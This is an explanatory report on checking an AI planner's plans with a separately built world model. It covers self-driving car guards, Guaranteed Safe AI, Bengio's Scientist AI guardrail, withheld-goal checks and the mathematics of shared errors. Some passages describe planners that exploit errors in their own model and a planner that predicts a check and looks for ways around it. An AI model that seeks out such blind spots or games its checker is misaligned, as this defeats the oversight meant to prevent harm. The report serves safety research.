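# Checking an AI planner's plans with an independent world model

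## What a planner, a world model and an independent check are

In artificial intelligence and robotics, a planner is the part of a system that chooses a sequence of actions by comparing the consequences predicted by a world model. A world model is whatever the system uses to predict the results of an action, whether a neural network learned it from data or an engineer wrote it by hand. Before the system acts, another component, the checker, may evaluate the plan and reject it. In an independent check, the checker uses a world model that was built separately from the planner's. Engineers add such checks because a plan that relies on an error in the planner's world model will look good when it is evaluated only with that model. How much an independent check helps depends on which errors the two models share.

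The idea of using a model of the world to choose actions is older than AI. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could "try out various alternatives, conclude which is the best of them". *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, defines a world model more technically, as a model that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. It treats the planner and the reward, the score that ranks outcomes, as separate from the world model.

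### The planning loop

For example, a delivery robot might have to take a parcel from the pavement outside an office building to the reception desk. The desk is twelve metres ahead, behind a closed glass door. Using the open side entrance would mean a detour of forty metres. The robot's world model can represent walls, kerbs, people and furniture, but not glass doors. Its laser scanner (lidar) measures distance by timing reflected light. Most of the light passes through the glass and reflects off the desk, so the robot's map shows clear floor all the way to the desk.

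The planner first generates candidate plans. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common procedure, the cross-entropy method, which begins with a batch of random action sequences. In this example, these might be several hundred combinations of speed and steering over the next fifteen seconds. The world model predicts step by step where each sequence would take the robot, and the planner scores each predicted ending. In *LaLa-World* (2026), a study of robot world models that accept actions in ordinary language, the score is the squared distance between the predicted final state and the goal, so lower is better. The robot can reach the desk within fifteen seconds only by going straight, so the sequences that go through the glass door score best. The planner keeps the best few sequences, fits a bell curve to them, draws a new batch from that curve and repeats. After some rounds,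 nearly all the candidates follow roughly the same straight line through the door.

The robot then carries out only the first action of the winning sequence, takes new sensor readings and plans again. This method, called model predictive control, protects against many surprises. If a pedestrian steps out, for example, the next scan shows the pedestrian and the next plan goes around them. But replanning can't keep the robot from hitting the glass door if the scans never detect the glass, because every new plan is still based on a clear floor and goes straight ahead.

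### Why the same model returns the same approval

J(a, M) is the score that plan a earns when model M predicts its outcome, with a higher score for a better outcome. A planner that uses M searches the candidates for the plan a* with the highest J(a, M). An own-model check judges a plan with the world model that produced it, so it only recomputes J(a*, M), the highest score the search found. A rule such as "reject any plan that scores below a threshold" can therefore reject a* only when M scores every candidate below the threshold. When the check runs M on the robot's plan, M again predicts that the robot will reach the desk without a collision.

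Some models contain randomness, so two runs of the same plan can give different results. Averaging over more runs gives a better estimate of what M predicts, but the door is missing from every run.

An own-model check can catch errors in the search. For example, if the planner used coarse time steps to save computing time, the check can repeat the prediction with finer ones. But it only tests whether M predicts that the plan will work. Chu and colleagues call such multi-step predictions "model-relative" because their reliability depends on the transitions the model has learned, and a long prediction can stay internally coherent while diverging from what would happen in the world.

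### Wrong predictions, missing things and wrong goals

A plan can be bad for several reasons, and a second world model helps with some of them. Suppose the lobby floor is wet. The robot's model has a variable for braking distance, but it predicts half a metre when the true distance is a metre and a half. Better data could correct this wrong prediction.

Correcting a number can't fix the glass door error, because the model has no way to represent a transparent obstacle. Chu and colleagues make the same distinction between parameter error and a model class that is "too narrow", where the failures continue until someone changes the model's structure. A blind spot is any class of situations that a model predicts wrongly without indicating uncertainty, or cannot represent at all. The glass door is a blind spot, and so is the wet floor if the model reports its half metre with full confidence.

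Now suppose the score counts only distance to the desk, and the shortest route crosses freshly poured concrete. The world model may correctly predict the ruts this would leave. A second world model would predict the same ruts, but neither prediction would lower the plan's score. A second world model can correct wrong predictions and supply missing things, but it can't by itself correct a wrong goal, which is the error here. To stop this plan, someone must change the score or give the checker its own list of unacceptable outcomes.

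### Degrees of independence

Design diversity is the practice of building components in different ways so that they will fail on different inputs. The table below lists degrees of design diversity, from the least separation to the most. Each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Change in the second model | What the two models still share |
|---|---|
| Another training run | The data, the design of the network, the team and the sensors; only the random starting point and the order of the examples differ |
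| Other data | The design of the network, including any inability to represent glass |
| Another architecture | The team, with its habits in labelling data and choosing test routes |
| Another developer | The types of sensor on the market, public datasets, common training in the field |
| Other sensors | The method of learning from examples, which does badly on cases that are rare in both sets of data |
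| Another formalism, such as physics equations | The written account of what the model must cover |
| Another specification | Whatever neither team thought of |

The top row describes an ensemble, in which the system combines or compares predictions from several models of the same kind, usually trained on the same data. Disagreement among the models can be a sign that a situation is unfamiliar. But if five networks all learned from laser scans that showed clear floor where the glass door stood, they will probably all predict clear floor there.

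Two accidents in Chicago suggest that systems from different developers can still share weaknesses. On 22 March 2026 a delivery robot from Serve Robotics drove through the glass wall of a bus shelter. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567* (2026) reports that, according to the company, all three of the robot's sensor systems failed to detect the wall. This is a coincident failure, in which two or more versions or models, here the sensor systems, fail on the same input. *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), an article on the website of GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that Serve's chief executive described the sensors as layers, one of which usually catches what another misses. Two days later a robot from another company, Coco Robotics, broke the glass of a different shelter. Coco said that muted light made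 the pane hard to detect and that a remote operator chose to steer through the shelter. Two crashes, both explained by the companies involved, are not enough to estimate a rate, but they show separate companies having trouble with the same material.

The physics of glass accounts for much of this. Weerakoon, Sathyamoorthy and colleagues (2024) point out in *TOPGN* that more than 90% of the light that falls on a transparent obstacle passes through it. Ordinary cameras do worse in dim or very bright scenes, and a laser scanner gets a usable reflection only at certain angles. The two sensors have different weaknesses, but both need light to come back from the pane.

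Glass does reflect sound. Hopkins, Murali and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots*, added an ultrasonic sensor to the depth camera of a small drone and tested it approaching a pane with objects behind it. Head-on, the ultrasonic reading raised recall (the share of the real glass that the system found) from 65.7% to 79.6%. At an angle of five degrees, recall was 41.3% with or without it. This suggests that the number of sensors is a poor measure of independence. According to *GlassFormer* (2026), a paper on glass detection by radar, ultrasonic sensors also have very coarse spatial resolution and react strongly to noise.

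Using a different formalism for the check adds less than one might expect if the check takes its input from the same source as the planner. Chu and colleagues note that a physics engine can verify whether a predicted step obeys mechanics, and that it immediately exposes violations such as one object passing through another. But if the robot's own map shows an empty floor, an engine using that map will simulate a box on wheels rolling across it and find no violation. According to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, engineers can build a guard for a self-driving car by traditional methods and have strong grounds for trusting its code, but a guard that simulates proposed actions against the car's perceived surroundings still depends on the car's perception. The remedy is either to find grounds for trusting the model of the surroundings or to base the guard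 on a different model.

A check within a single system can also be only partly independent. *GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a mapping program that proposes positions for glass panes from laser points, then compares the angle of each proposed pane with an angle calculated from the camera image. As the paper states, this test checks orientation but not distance, so a pane placed at the wrong depth can pass until the robot has viewed it from other positions. The laser proposal and the image test also start from the same detected outline of the glass, so if the detector misses a pane, there is no proposal to test.

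At the bottom of the table, the change is to written rules. After the crashes, Coco told its operators never to drive through bus shelters, however clear the way appears, and Serve made its robots slow down near them. These rules depend on location, so they apply even when no sensor detects the glass. But they cover only bus shelters, so they don't help the robot outside the office building.

### Veto, majority vote and fallback

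A rule determines how a checker's judgement affects a plan. Under a veto, the checker's objection alone stops the plan. Under a majority vote, several models judge the plan, and it goes ahead if more than half approve. N-version programming, the classic use of voting, means writing several programs separately to one specification and taking a vote on their outputs. Later experiments tested whether such programs fail independently.

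The choice of voting rule matters most when models make the same errors. Suppose three models check the route through the glass door, one using data from a laser scanner, one from a camera and one from an ultrasonic sensor. If the two light-based models miss the pane, a majority vote approves the plan two to one. Giving the ultrasonic model a veto stops the plan, but it also lets a noisy ultrasonic sensor halt the robot in front of an open doorway.

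A fallback is what the system does after the checker rejects a plan. The robot might stop, slow down, hand over to a person or try its next-best plan, although the next-best plan from the same planner is probably almost identical to the rejected one. Stopping also carries risks. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that a car's automatic emergency brake can cause a rear-end collision, and they suggest adding a layer between the main driving system and the brake, with a different and perhaps simpler model. In their example, the main system classifies an object as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, but the middle layer detects an unclassified, possibly hazardous obstruction and has the car change lanes early. This layer does not have to guarantee safety, only reduce how often the car needs the emergency brake.

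A checker can approve a plan that leads to harm (a missed bad plan) or reject a plan that would have been safe (a false alarm). Guo and colleagues' definition of a correct map rules out the same two kinds of error. Every part of space that contains glass must appear as occupied ("no miss"), and every part without a physical surface must appear as free ("no spill"). From the same camera views, their program covered 82% of the glass, against at most 61% for the methods they compared it with, and wrongly blocked between 5 and 17 times less free space per frame. Both figures are needed because a map that marked every doorway as glass would miss no glass there but would prevent the robot from making deliveries.

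### What the evidence has to measure

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a checker's worth. Suppose a planner proposes 1,000 plans, of which 20 run through glass. A checker that approves every plan is right about 980 of them, or 98%, but stops none of the 20 collisions. A second checker rejects 15 of the 20, along with 40 safe plans. It is right about only 955 plans, but it cuts the collisions from 20 to 5. A better way to compare the checkers is by how often each one approves a plan that the planner is wrong about, which is always for the first and one time in four for the second.

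Testing a checker on randomly chosen bad plans doesn't show whether it will catch the bad plans a planner produces. A planner's search tends to find plans that score well only because the planner's model is wrong about them. Researchers call this model exploitation, and experiments with learned world models have measured it. A checker whose model has the same errors will approve these plans, even if it catches other bad plans.

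Bloomfield and Rushby, who favour diverse designs, see little doubt that systems that use them are generally more reliable than a single version. They write that the hard part is showing that diversity helps in a particular case and estimating by how much. An estimate requires both models' evaluations of the same plans and a record of what happened, or would have happened, when the robot reached the door.

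## Proposals for checking plans with a separately built model

### Guards for self-driving cars

In safety engineering, a guard is a checker that monitors a system in operation and can override it. A guard that simulates manoeuvres in the planner's own model inherits that model's errors, so Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers either to establish that the model can be trusted or to give the guard a different, trustworthy one.

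*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains why this is difficult. It divides a world model into two parts. The local model records what is around the car, such as lanes, vehicles and pedestrians, and where each thing is. The domain model describes how these things behave, including braking, tyre friction and human reaction times. Engineers can write the guard's domain model by hand and verify it. The local model usually comes from machine learning applied to camera images and laser scans, and nobody can yet show that it is accurate enough.

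The table below shows how Bloomfield and Rushby rate guards with different local models. They ask whether engineers can justify, before the car goes into use, a claim such as "no more than one failure in a million demands".

| Source of the guard's local model | Can engineers justify strong confidence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's own local model | No | The guard may be free of bugs and still check plans against a wrong model |
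| A second machine-learning system with its own local model | No | The second model may help, but neither model has been shown to be accurate |
| Two different machine-learning systems that contribute to one shared model | Only weakly | The difference between the systems gives some reason to trust the shared model |
| Conventional software and a simple sensor | Yes, for a narrow task | Engineers can analyse the whole guard, though its interventions are crude |

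A second machine-learning system has a lower rating than one might expect, given that an independent check adds a separate model. Bloomfield and Rushby think a second system should improve safety. But if two systems each fail once in 10,000 demands, they will fail together only once in 100 million demands if their failures are independent. Testing can't feasibly confirm a rate that low, and the failures may not be independent, because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret.

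### The cardboard box, layer by layer

For the near term, Bloomfield and Rushby propose combining guards that use different models. In their example, a car classifies an object as a cardboard box. The object might really be a steel toolbox.

The primary system has the most detailed model. It distinguishes cars from bicycles and pedestrians, and estimates where drivers are looking, to predict how they will move. It has classified the object as cardboard, so it predicts that driving over it will be harmless. A check that used the same model would repeat that prediction.

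The emergency system has the simplest model. It might consist of a radar and some control laws based on the physics of braking. It has no category for boxes, so it detects a box only as an obstruction and brakes hard when the car gets close. Engineers can justify strong confidence in it under limited conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour.

The safety system is between them. It also uses machine learning but builds a simpler model than the primary system does. For example, it might represent every object as an unlabelled shape with a wide margin around it. It can't distinguish cardboard from steel, so it treats the object as a possible hazard and has the car change lanes while there is still room.

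The safety system stops the bad plan because its model doesn't include the primary system's incorrect label. If it had used the primary system's list of objects, it would have received the label "cardboard box" too. Bloomfield and Rushby criticize several published safety layers for self-driving cars because they check actions against the primary system's local model and so can inherit its errors.

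The extra layers have drawbacks. If the object really is cardboard, the lane change was unnecessary. The primary system must also avoid setting off the emergency brake, so it may have to give up a safe and efficient manoeuvre. The primary and safety systems can also both miss the same object, leaving only the emergency brake.

The example is a thought experiment and doesn't estimate how often the middle layer would help. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a precedent in nuclear power stations, where a control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range and a shutdown system stops it if necessary. The limitation system almost certainly reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. However, all three systems use conventional software.

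In the longer term, Bloomfield and Rushby would prefer to make the primary model trustworthy. They suggest a design in which the car uses its model to predict what its sensors will detect next, then corrects the model when the prediction is wrong. A large error, which they call a surprise, triggers a slower and more thorough process. In their example, a vehicle suddenly disappears from view. The slower process might infer that an undetected white truck is blocking the view, add the truck to the model and move the car into another lane.

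This design tests the model against the world, which a check using the planner's own model doesn't do. But it depends on whether the sensors can detect the error. In the case of the delivery robot and the glass door, the model predicts that the laser will reach the reception desk, and most of the light does. The sensor readings would probably match the model's predictions until the robot hit the glass.

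### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a checker that approves an AI system's output only with a quantitative guarantee of safety. Its world model describes mathematically how the output would affect the world, and its safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Its verifier then tries to prove that the output meets the specification according to the world model, or to calculate an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The planner can be an opaque neural network, because the guarantee doesn't depend on how the planner works.

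"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, the model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, it consists of causal models that human experts have fully audited, and at level 4, someone has formally proved that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the safety specification must hold in every possible world.

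A model that experts have audited will often be separate from whatever the planner learned, but Guaranteed Safe AI doesn't require this. Dalrymple and colleagues describe some automated planners as "self-verifying" because they produce plans that meet a formal specification in the model they plan with, which this report calls an own-model check. The value of such a check depends on the quality of that one model, so Guaranteed Safe AI is closer to Bloomfield and Rushby's idea of making the primary model trustworthy than to their idea of adding a different one.

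A proof about a model also applies to the world only to the extent that the model is correct. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a plan of n steps provably meets the specification in the model, the plan should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% for a plan of 100 steps and about 37% for a plan of 1,000 steps.

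The error rate has to hold for the steps in the plan being checked. If engineers estimate it from ordinary deliveries, but the planner searches for unusual routes that the verifier will accept, the model may be wrong more often on those routes than on ordinary ones. And if the model leaves out glass, the verifier can correctly prove that the robot's route is clear in the model even when glass blocks the real route.

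Dalrymple and colleagues suggest two protections against such errors. The first is to include uncertainty in the model. For example, a pedestrian's movements are hard to predict, so the model can specify a set of possible movements, and the verifier must show that the plan is safe for all of them. This causes more false alarms, since the set will include movements that hardly anyone makes. The second is to monitor the system while it runs and switch to a trustworthy backup if the observations contradict the model. A self-driving car needs such a backup because switching off its controller in traffic would be dangerous.

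One possible objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is a reasonable argument that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that people could audit them. They accept that accuracy and interpretability may conflict, especially in models of human behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposal speculative.

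The main attempt to put it into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical areas with mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifying "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said he had cancelled the plan to fund a specialised machine-learning team because general-purpose AI was improving so quickly that he expected it to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway.

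The programme has since scaled back its ambitions for gatekeepers. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027.

Cybersecurity is also an easier test of the idea. A proof about software requires a model of the program and of what an attacker can do, rather than of a physical space like the delivery robot's lobby, whose model omitted the glass door. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. Ammann still lists physical control systems with monitors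 and backup controllers as a later application.

### Bengio's predictor as a guardrail

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, proposes checking an AI agent's actions with Scientist AI, a system that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. In *Introducing LawZero*, he describes using it as a guardrail that rejects any proposed action it predicts is likely to cause harm. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop Scientist AI.

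*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a LawZero team led by Bengio, states the rule mathematically. The guardrail compares the log-odds of a harmful event if the system gives an output with the log-odds if it abstains. The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If giving the output would raise the log-odds by at least a threshold α, the system withholds it.

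For example, if α is 2, the guardrail blocks an action that raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, because this multiplies the odds by about ten and adds 2.3 to the log-odds. An action that raises the probability from 50% to 60% adds only 0.4, so it passes. The rule is therefore much stricter about new dangers than about making an existing danger somewhat worse. According to the paper, situations in which abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis and a cautious default action.

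The case for trusting the predictor depends on how LawZero proposes to train it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes two main features. First, the predictor learns to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it can learn from human writing without adopting the writers' goals and biases. Second, training never rewards the predictor for what happens as a result of its answers, a property LawZero calls consequence invariance. The hope is that the predictor will then have no incentive to distort a prediction to get a plan approved. According to the paper, under certain conditions, training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm, because this would require coordinated dishonesty across many answers.

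This argument addresses dishonesty, but an honest predictor can still be ignorant. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that people can trust such a predictor when it expresses high confidence. But if neither the planner nor the predictor has learned that a chemical reacts with a certain cleaning fluid, the predictor may honestly report a low probability of harm. A cautious threshold allows for some estimation error, but nobody can choose the right margin for a danger that is missing from the model.

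The predictor would therefore be more independent for some kinds of error than for others. Its training objective differs from an ordinary AI agent's, so the two should be less likely to share unwanted goals. Their knowledge may overlap much more, since both learn from human writing. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that LawZero also planned to use open-source AI models in training, which could introduce more shared errors.

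Future designs may separate the planner from the checker even less. Wiblin (2026), introducing an interview with Bengio recorded in April, reports that Bengio now thinks the predictor can be turned into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. If the same predictor chose the actions and then judged them, the guardrail would be an own-model check. Its judgments might still be honest, but it would have the same blind spots as the planner.

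*AI Safety* (2026) recommends using the predictor alongside independent verification and operational controls. In its example, an AI agent proposes to install a software patch, and the predictor estimates the likely benefits, harms and uncertainty before the patch is installed. Separate verification would be useful here because an error in the predictor's knowledge of the software would not necessarily affect a test of the patch itself.

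### Separate roles and withheld goals

According to Dalrymple and colleagues, Eric Drexler's 2023 Open Agency Model describes safe AI systems as interacting parts that separately specify the problem, solve it and check the solution. The checker therefore has a different task from the planner, one that doesn't include defending the plan. But the two could still be copies of one model, and so have the same knowledge.

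*Detect Goodhart and shut down*, Gillen's post on the forum LessWrong, proposes separating the goals instead. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Gillen compares the problem to overfitting in machine learning, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. Researchers detect overfitting by keeping some examples out of training and testing the model on them afterwards. Gillen suggests doing the same with parts of a goal.

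Suppose someone asks an AI system for coffee. The planner's goal is to have hot coffee on the desk within five minutes. The designers withhold other conditions from the planner, such as no loud noises, normal use of water and energy in the building, and coffee that comes from the cupboard. Once the planner finds a plan, the system checks whether it also meets the withheld conditions. If it does, that is good evidence in the plan's favor, because the planner wasn't trying to meet them.

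However, the system makes this check with the planner's own world model. In the example of the robot and the wet concrete, this could work well. The model correctly predicts the ruts, so the plan would fail a withheld condition that floors must stay undamaged. The check wouldn't help with the glass door, because the model would predict a quiet trip across an empty floor, and the plan would pass even if the designers withheld the condition "no loud noises". Gillen's check can therefore catch a wrong goal, which a second world model can't do by itself, but it can't catch a blind spot in the planner's model.

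Gillen also points out that if the designers keep revising the goal until a plan passes, they are in effect training on the withheld conditions, and that a planner that can predict the test may look for ways around it. To deal with this, Gillen proposes giving the system a conditional goal: pursue the goal if it was correctly specified, and otherwise shut down. The system finds out which applies by working out what plan it would produce if it were pursuing the goal alone, then testing that plan on the withheld conditions. Gillen says the scheme works only if that planning step contains no information about the test.

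A commenter on *Detect Goodhart and shut down* objected that the check would also block clever, unexpected solutions. Gillen replied that it wouldn't if the withheld conditions included only things that people want. This is hard to ensure. In the coffee example, most people want quiet, but many wouldn't mind if the coffee came from a café instead of the cupboard.

### The case for checking with the planner's own model

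Checking a plan with the planner's own model uses what is often the best predictor available and adds little expense. A second model may need its own data, sensors and engineers. Building one as capable as the planner can be especially expensive, judging by LawZero's budget. LawZero started with about $30 million, and BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that it has since secured 300 million Canadian dollars, partly for computing power.

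A checker with a weaker model can also reject good plans because it lacks information. Suppose the delivery robot's planner has learned that a certain sliding door opens when the robot approaches. A checker that treats every closed door as a wall will reject any route through it. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that managing two different models without false alarms is difficult.

Whether the false alarms are acceptable depends on how bad they are compared with the failures the checker prevents. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 plans would fail, and that a weak but independent checker catches 8 of them while rejecting 100 safe plans. Suppose also that a check using the planner's own model approves all 1,000. The independent checker is worth using if one failure is worse than 12.5 false alarms. That is probably true if a failure breaks a glass door and a false alarm causes a forty-metre detour, but it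 may not be true if each false alarm makes a car brake hard on a highway.

An engineer with a limited budget might do better to improve the planner's model than to build a second one. People make a similar argument about programs written separately to the same specification. But improving the model is different from checking a plan by running the same model again.

### How capable the checker must be

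TRT World quotes Bengio as saying that the guardrail must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors. A capable planner may find a plan that causes harm in a way that a simpler model can't represent. For example, if the proposed action is a change to a large computer program, a checker that doesn't understand the program can't predict what the change will do. Wiblin reports that critics of Bengio's approach doubt it can keep up with the most advanced AI systems, because those systems are improving so quickly and cost so much to match.

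Checking a plan can be much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the rules of chess are far simpler than a strategy for playing it well. A short program can reject an illegal move even when a grandmaster makes it. They add that a few hundred lines of code can verify a mathematical proof that was very hard to discover. Designers try to use this advantage when they pair language models with external verifiers.

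Some safety requirements are similarly simple. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain area. The guard needs data on the aircraft's position, its limits of movement and the boundary. It doesn't need the AI system's reasons for choosing the route, because any route out of the area must cross the boundary. The delivery robot could have a similar checker that used the architect's drawings of the building. The checker would have no information about pedestrians or wet floors, but it could veto a route through a door that the drawings showed as glass. It would miss a glass partition that the owners had added since the architect made the drawings.

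A requirement that sounds narrow can still need a broad world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. The checker can be fairly simple if it only has to refuse sequences on a fixed list. But if it has to refuse any sequence that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, it needs to predict the biological effects of sequences that nobody has seen before. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would also require a very detailed world model.

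Bengio's requirement is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it is reasonable for a checker that has to recognise every kind of harm. A simpler checker can be enough for a particular harm when every route to that harm passes through something the checker's model represents, as with the aircraft's boundary. Such a checker gives no protection against other harms. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but didn't work at all against side collisions at intersections.

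## The mathematics of shared errors

The planner's world model and the checker's can both be wrong about the same plan. How often this happens depends on how similar the models are and how many plans the planner searches.

### How search inflates the winning score

Suppose a planner compares 100 delivery routes, each of which would really take the robot 300 seconds. Its world model is right on average, but each prediction contains a random error with a standard deviation (a measure of typical size) of 10 seconds. Some routes will therefore look faster than others by luck. The planner picks the route with the shortest predicted time, which will be about 275 seconds on average, but the robot will still take 300 seconds to complete it.

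More generally, let s be the standard deviation of the errors and n the number of equally good plans. If the errors follow a bell curve and are independent of one another, the planner overrates the plan it picks by an average of

s × m(n),

where m(n) is the expected value of the largest of n random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This is 0.85 for 3 plans, 1.54 for 10, about 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million. A longer search therefore makes the overrating worse, though each extra plan adds less than the one before.

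Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote about business decisions, such as how to develop an oil field, but the same mathematics applies to any choice based on estimates.

The curse holds even when the errors aren't normally distributed and the plans aren't equally good. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* by comparing the plan with the highest score (the winner) to the plan that is really best. The winner's score is at least as high as the best plan's score, and its true value is at most the best plan's true value. The model therefore overrates the winner by at least as much as it overrates the best plan. An unbiased model overrates the best plan by zero on average, so on average it overrates the winner by zero or more.

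The effect is weaker when some plans are clearly better than others. With three plans whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the overrating is 0.54s instead of 0.85s, and with gaps of three standard deviations it is only 0.07s. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. Their original paper understated the effect because of a simulation error, giving 0.22s for gaps of one standard deviation.

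The effect is also weaker when the model makes similar errors about all the plans. If the model overestimates the robot's top speed, every route looks too fast and none gains an advantage. When the errors for any two plans have correlation c, the search adds s × √(1 − c) × m(n), which at c = 0.75 is half the amount for uncorrelated errors. If a planner refines its candidates until they are nearly identical, the last hundred add less inflation than a hundred unrelated routes would. Correlation reduces only the error that the search adds, so the error about top speed remains.

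An inflated score doesn't always lead to a bad choice. In the example, the robot loses nothing by picking one 300-second route over another. The inflation does harm if the system uses the score to decide whether to act at all, or if the model is less accurate about some plans than others. Suppose 90 of the routes are familiar, take 300 seconds and have errors of 10 seconds, while the other 10 are unfamiliar, take 310 seconds and have errors of 40 seconds. The planner will pick one of the slower, unfamiliar routes about 88% of the time.

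### What a second model corrects

Now suppose a checker predicts the time for the winning route with its own model, whose errors are also of size s. Let r be the correlation between the two models' errors about the same plan. The checker's error is then r times the planner's error, plus a part unrelated to it. The search has raised the planner's error to s × m(n) on average, but it has no effect on the unrelated part, which still averages zero. The checker therefore overrates the winner by

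r × s × m(n).

With 100 routes and r = 0.6, this is about 1.5 times s, so the checker predicts 285 seconds on average. When the planner's own model does the check, r is 1 and it predicts 275 seconds again. If the errors are unrelated, r is 0 and the checker predicts 300 seconds on average, which is correct.

A cruder model can be a better checker than a more precise one. If the checker's errors are 15 seconds instead of 10 but their correlation with the planner's is only 0.2, it overrates the winning plan by about 7.5 seconds, half as much as the checker with r = 0.6. But its individual predictions vary more, which leads to more false alarms.

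Even a moderate correlation can weaken a veto considerably. Suppose the checker rejects any route that it expects to take more than 290 seconds. It should reject all 100 routes. A checker with errors of 10 seconds rejects a randomly picked route 84% of the time, but with r = 0.6 it rejects the route that the planner picked only about 27% of the time. Testing the checker on random bad routes would therefore greatly overestimate how often it rejects the planner's choice.

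If each model's error is the sum of a part common to all models of its kind and a part of its own, the correlation r is the common part's share of the variance. Averaging the predictions of an ensemble removes the individual parts but leaves the common part. With r = 0.6, even a very large ensemble has errors of about 0.77s, so a planner that searches 100 routes with it overrates its choice by about 1.9s. Another model of the same kind would overrate that choice by the same 1.9s on average, because the ensemble's only remaining error is the part they all share.

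### The same remedy in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns from rewards which actions to take. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates an action's value as the immediate reward plus the highest estimated value among the actions available next. Because of the optimizer's curse, that highest estimate tends to be too high, and Q-learning then uses the inflated value to estimate the values of other actions.

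*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) demonstrated this with simulated roulette. The player could walk away or make any of 170 bets, nearly all of which lose about five cents per dollar on average. After 100,000 rounds of learning, ordinary Q-learning valued every bet at more than $20. A different learning schedule lowered this only to a little under $10.

Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, each learned from separate experiences. One set picks the action and the other estimates its value. In the roulette test, Double Q-learning converged much more quickly. Van Hasselt proved that if both sets start from unbiased samples, the second set's estimate of the chosen action's value is right on average. This is the r = 0 case above. The estimate may still be lower than the value of the best action, because the first set won't always pick that action.

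Most later systems replaced the tables of values with neural networks, and the popular version, Double DQN, trains only one network. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) reports that Double DQN removes only part of the overestimation. In its experiments, training two value functions reduced overestimation further and performed better overall on 57 Atari games. The two functions still aren't fully independent, because they learn partly from each other's estimates.

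Smith and Winkler recommend another remedy, which needs no second model: treat a high score sceptically and move it towards the average. If the plans' true values vary with standard deviation v, and both the values and the errors follow bell curves, the right discount is to multiply the score's distance from the average by v²/(v² + s²). When v and s are equal, for example, half of a plan's apparent advantage is real. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to know v and s. Nobody knows them when there is a blind spot. A discount also doesn't show which of two high-scoring plans depends on an error, as a second model sometimes can.

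### What the exploitability theorems prove

The selection formula treats errors as random noise. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, proves a result that holds for errors of any kind. It concerns policies, or rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. Two world models are exploitable if, for some policies A and B, one model scores A above B and the other scores B above A. If one of the models is the real world, a planner using the other can prefer a policy that is actually worse.

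The main theorem states that any two models are exploitable if four conditions hold:

- There are finitely many situations and actions.
- The set of policies is rich enough. For at least one policy, it must also contain every slight adjustment of that policy's probabilities.
- Neither model gives all the policies the same score.
- The models don't rank all the policies in the same order.

Two rankings can differ without contradicting each other, so the last condition does not assume the conclusion. For example, a coarse model might rank two policies as tied where a finer model prefers one of them. An engineer might want a checker that is coarse in this way, because it would miss some differences but never reverse one. The theorem rules out such a checker for rich sets of policies.

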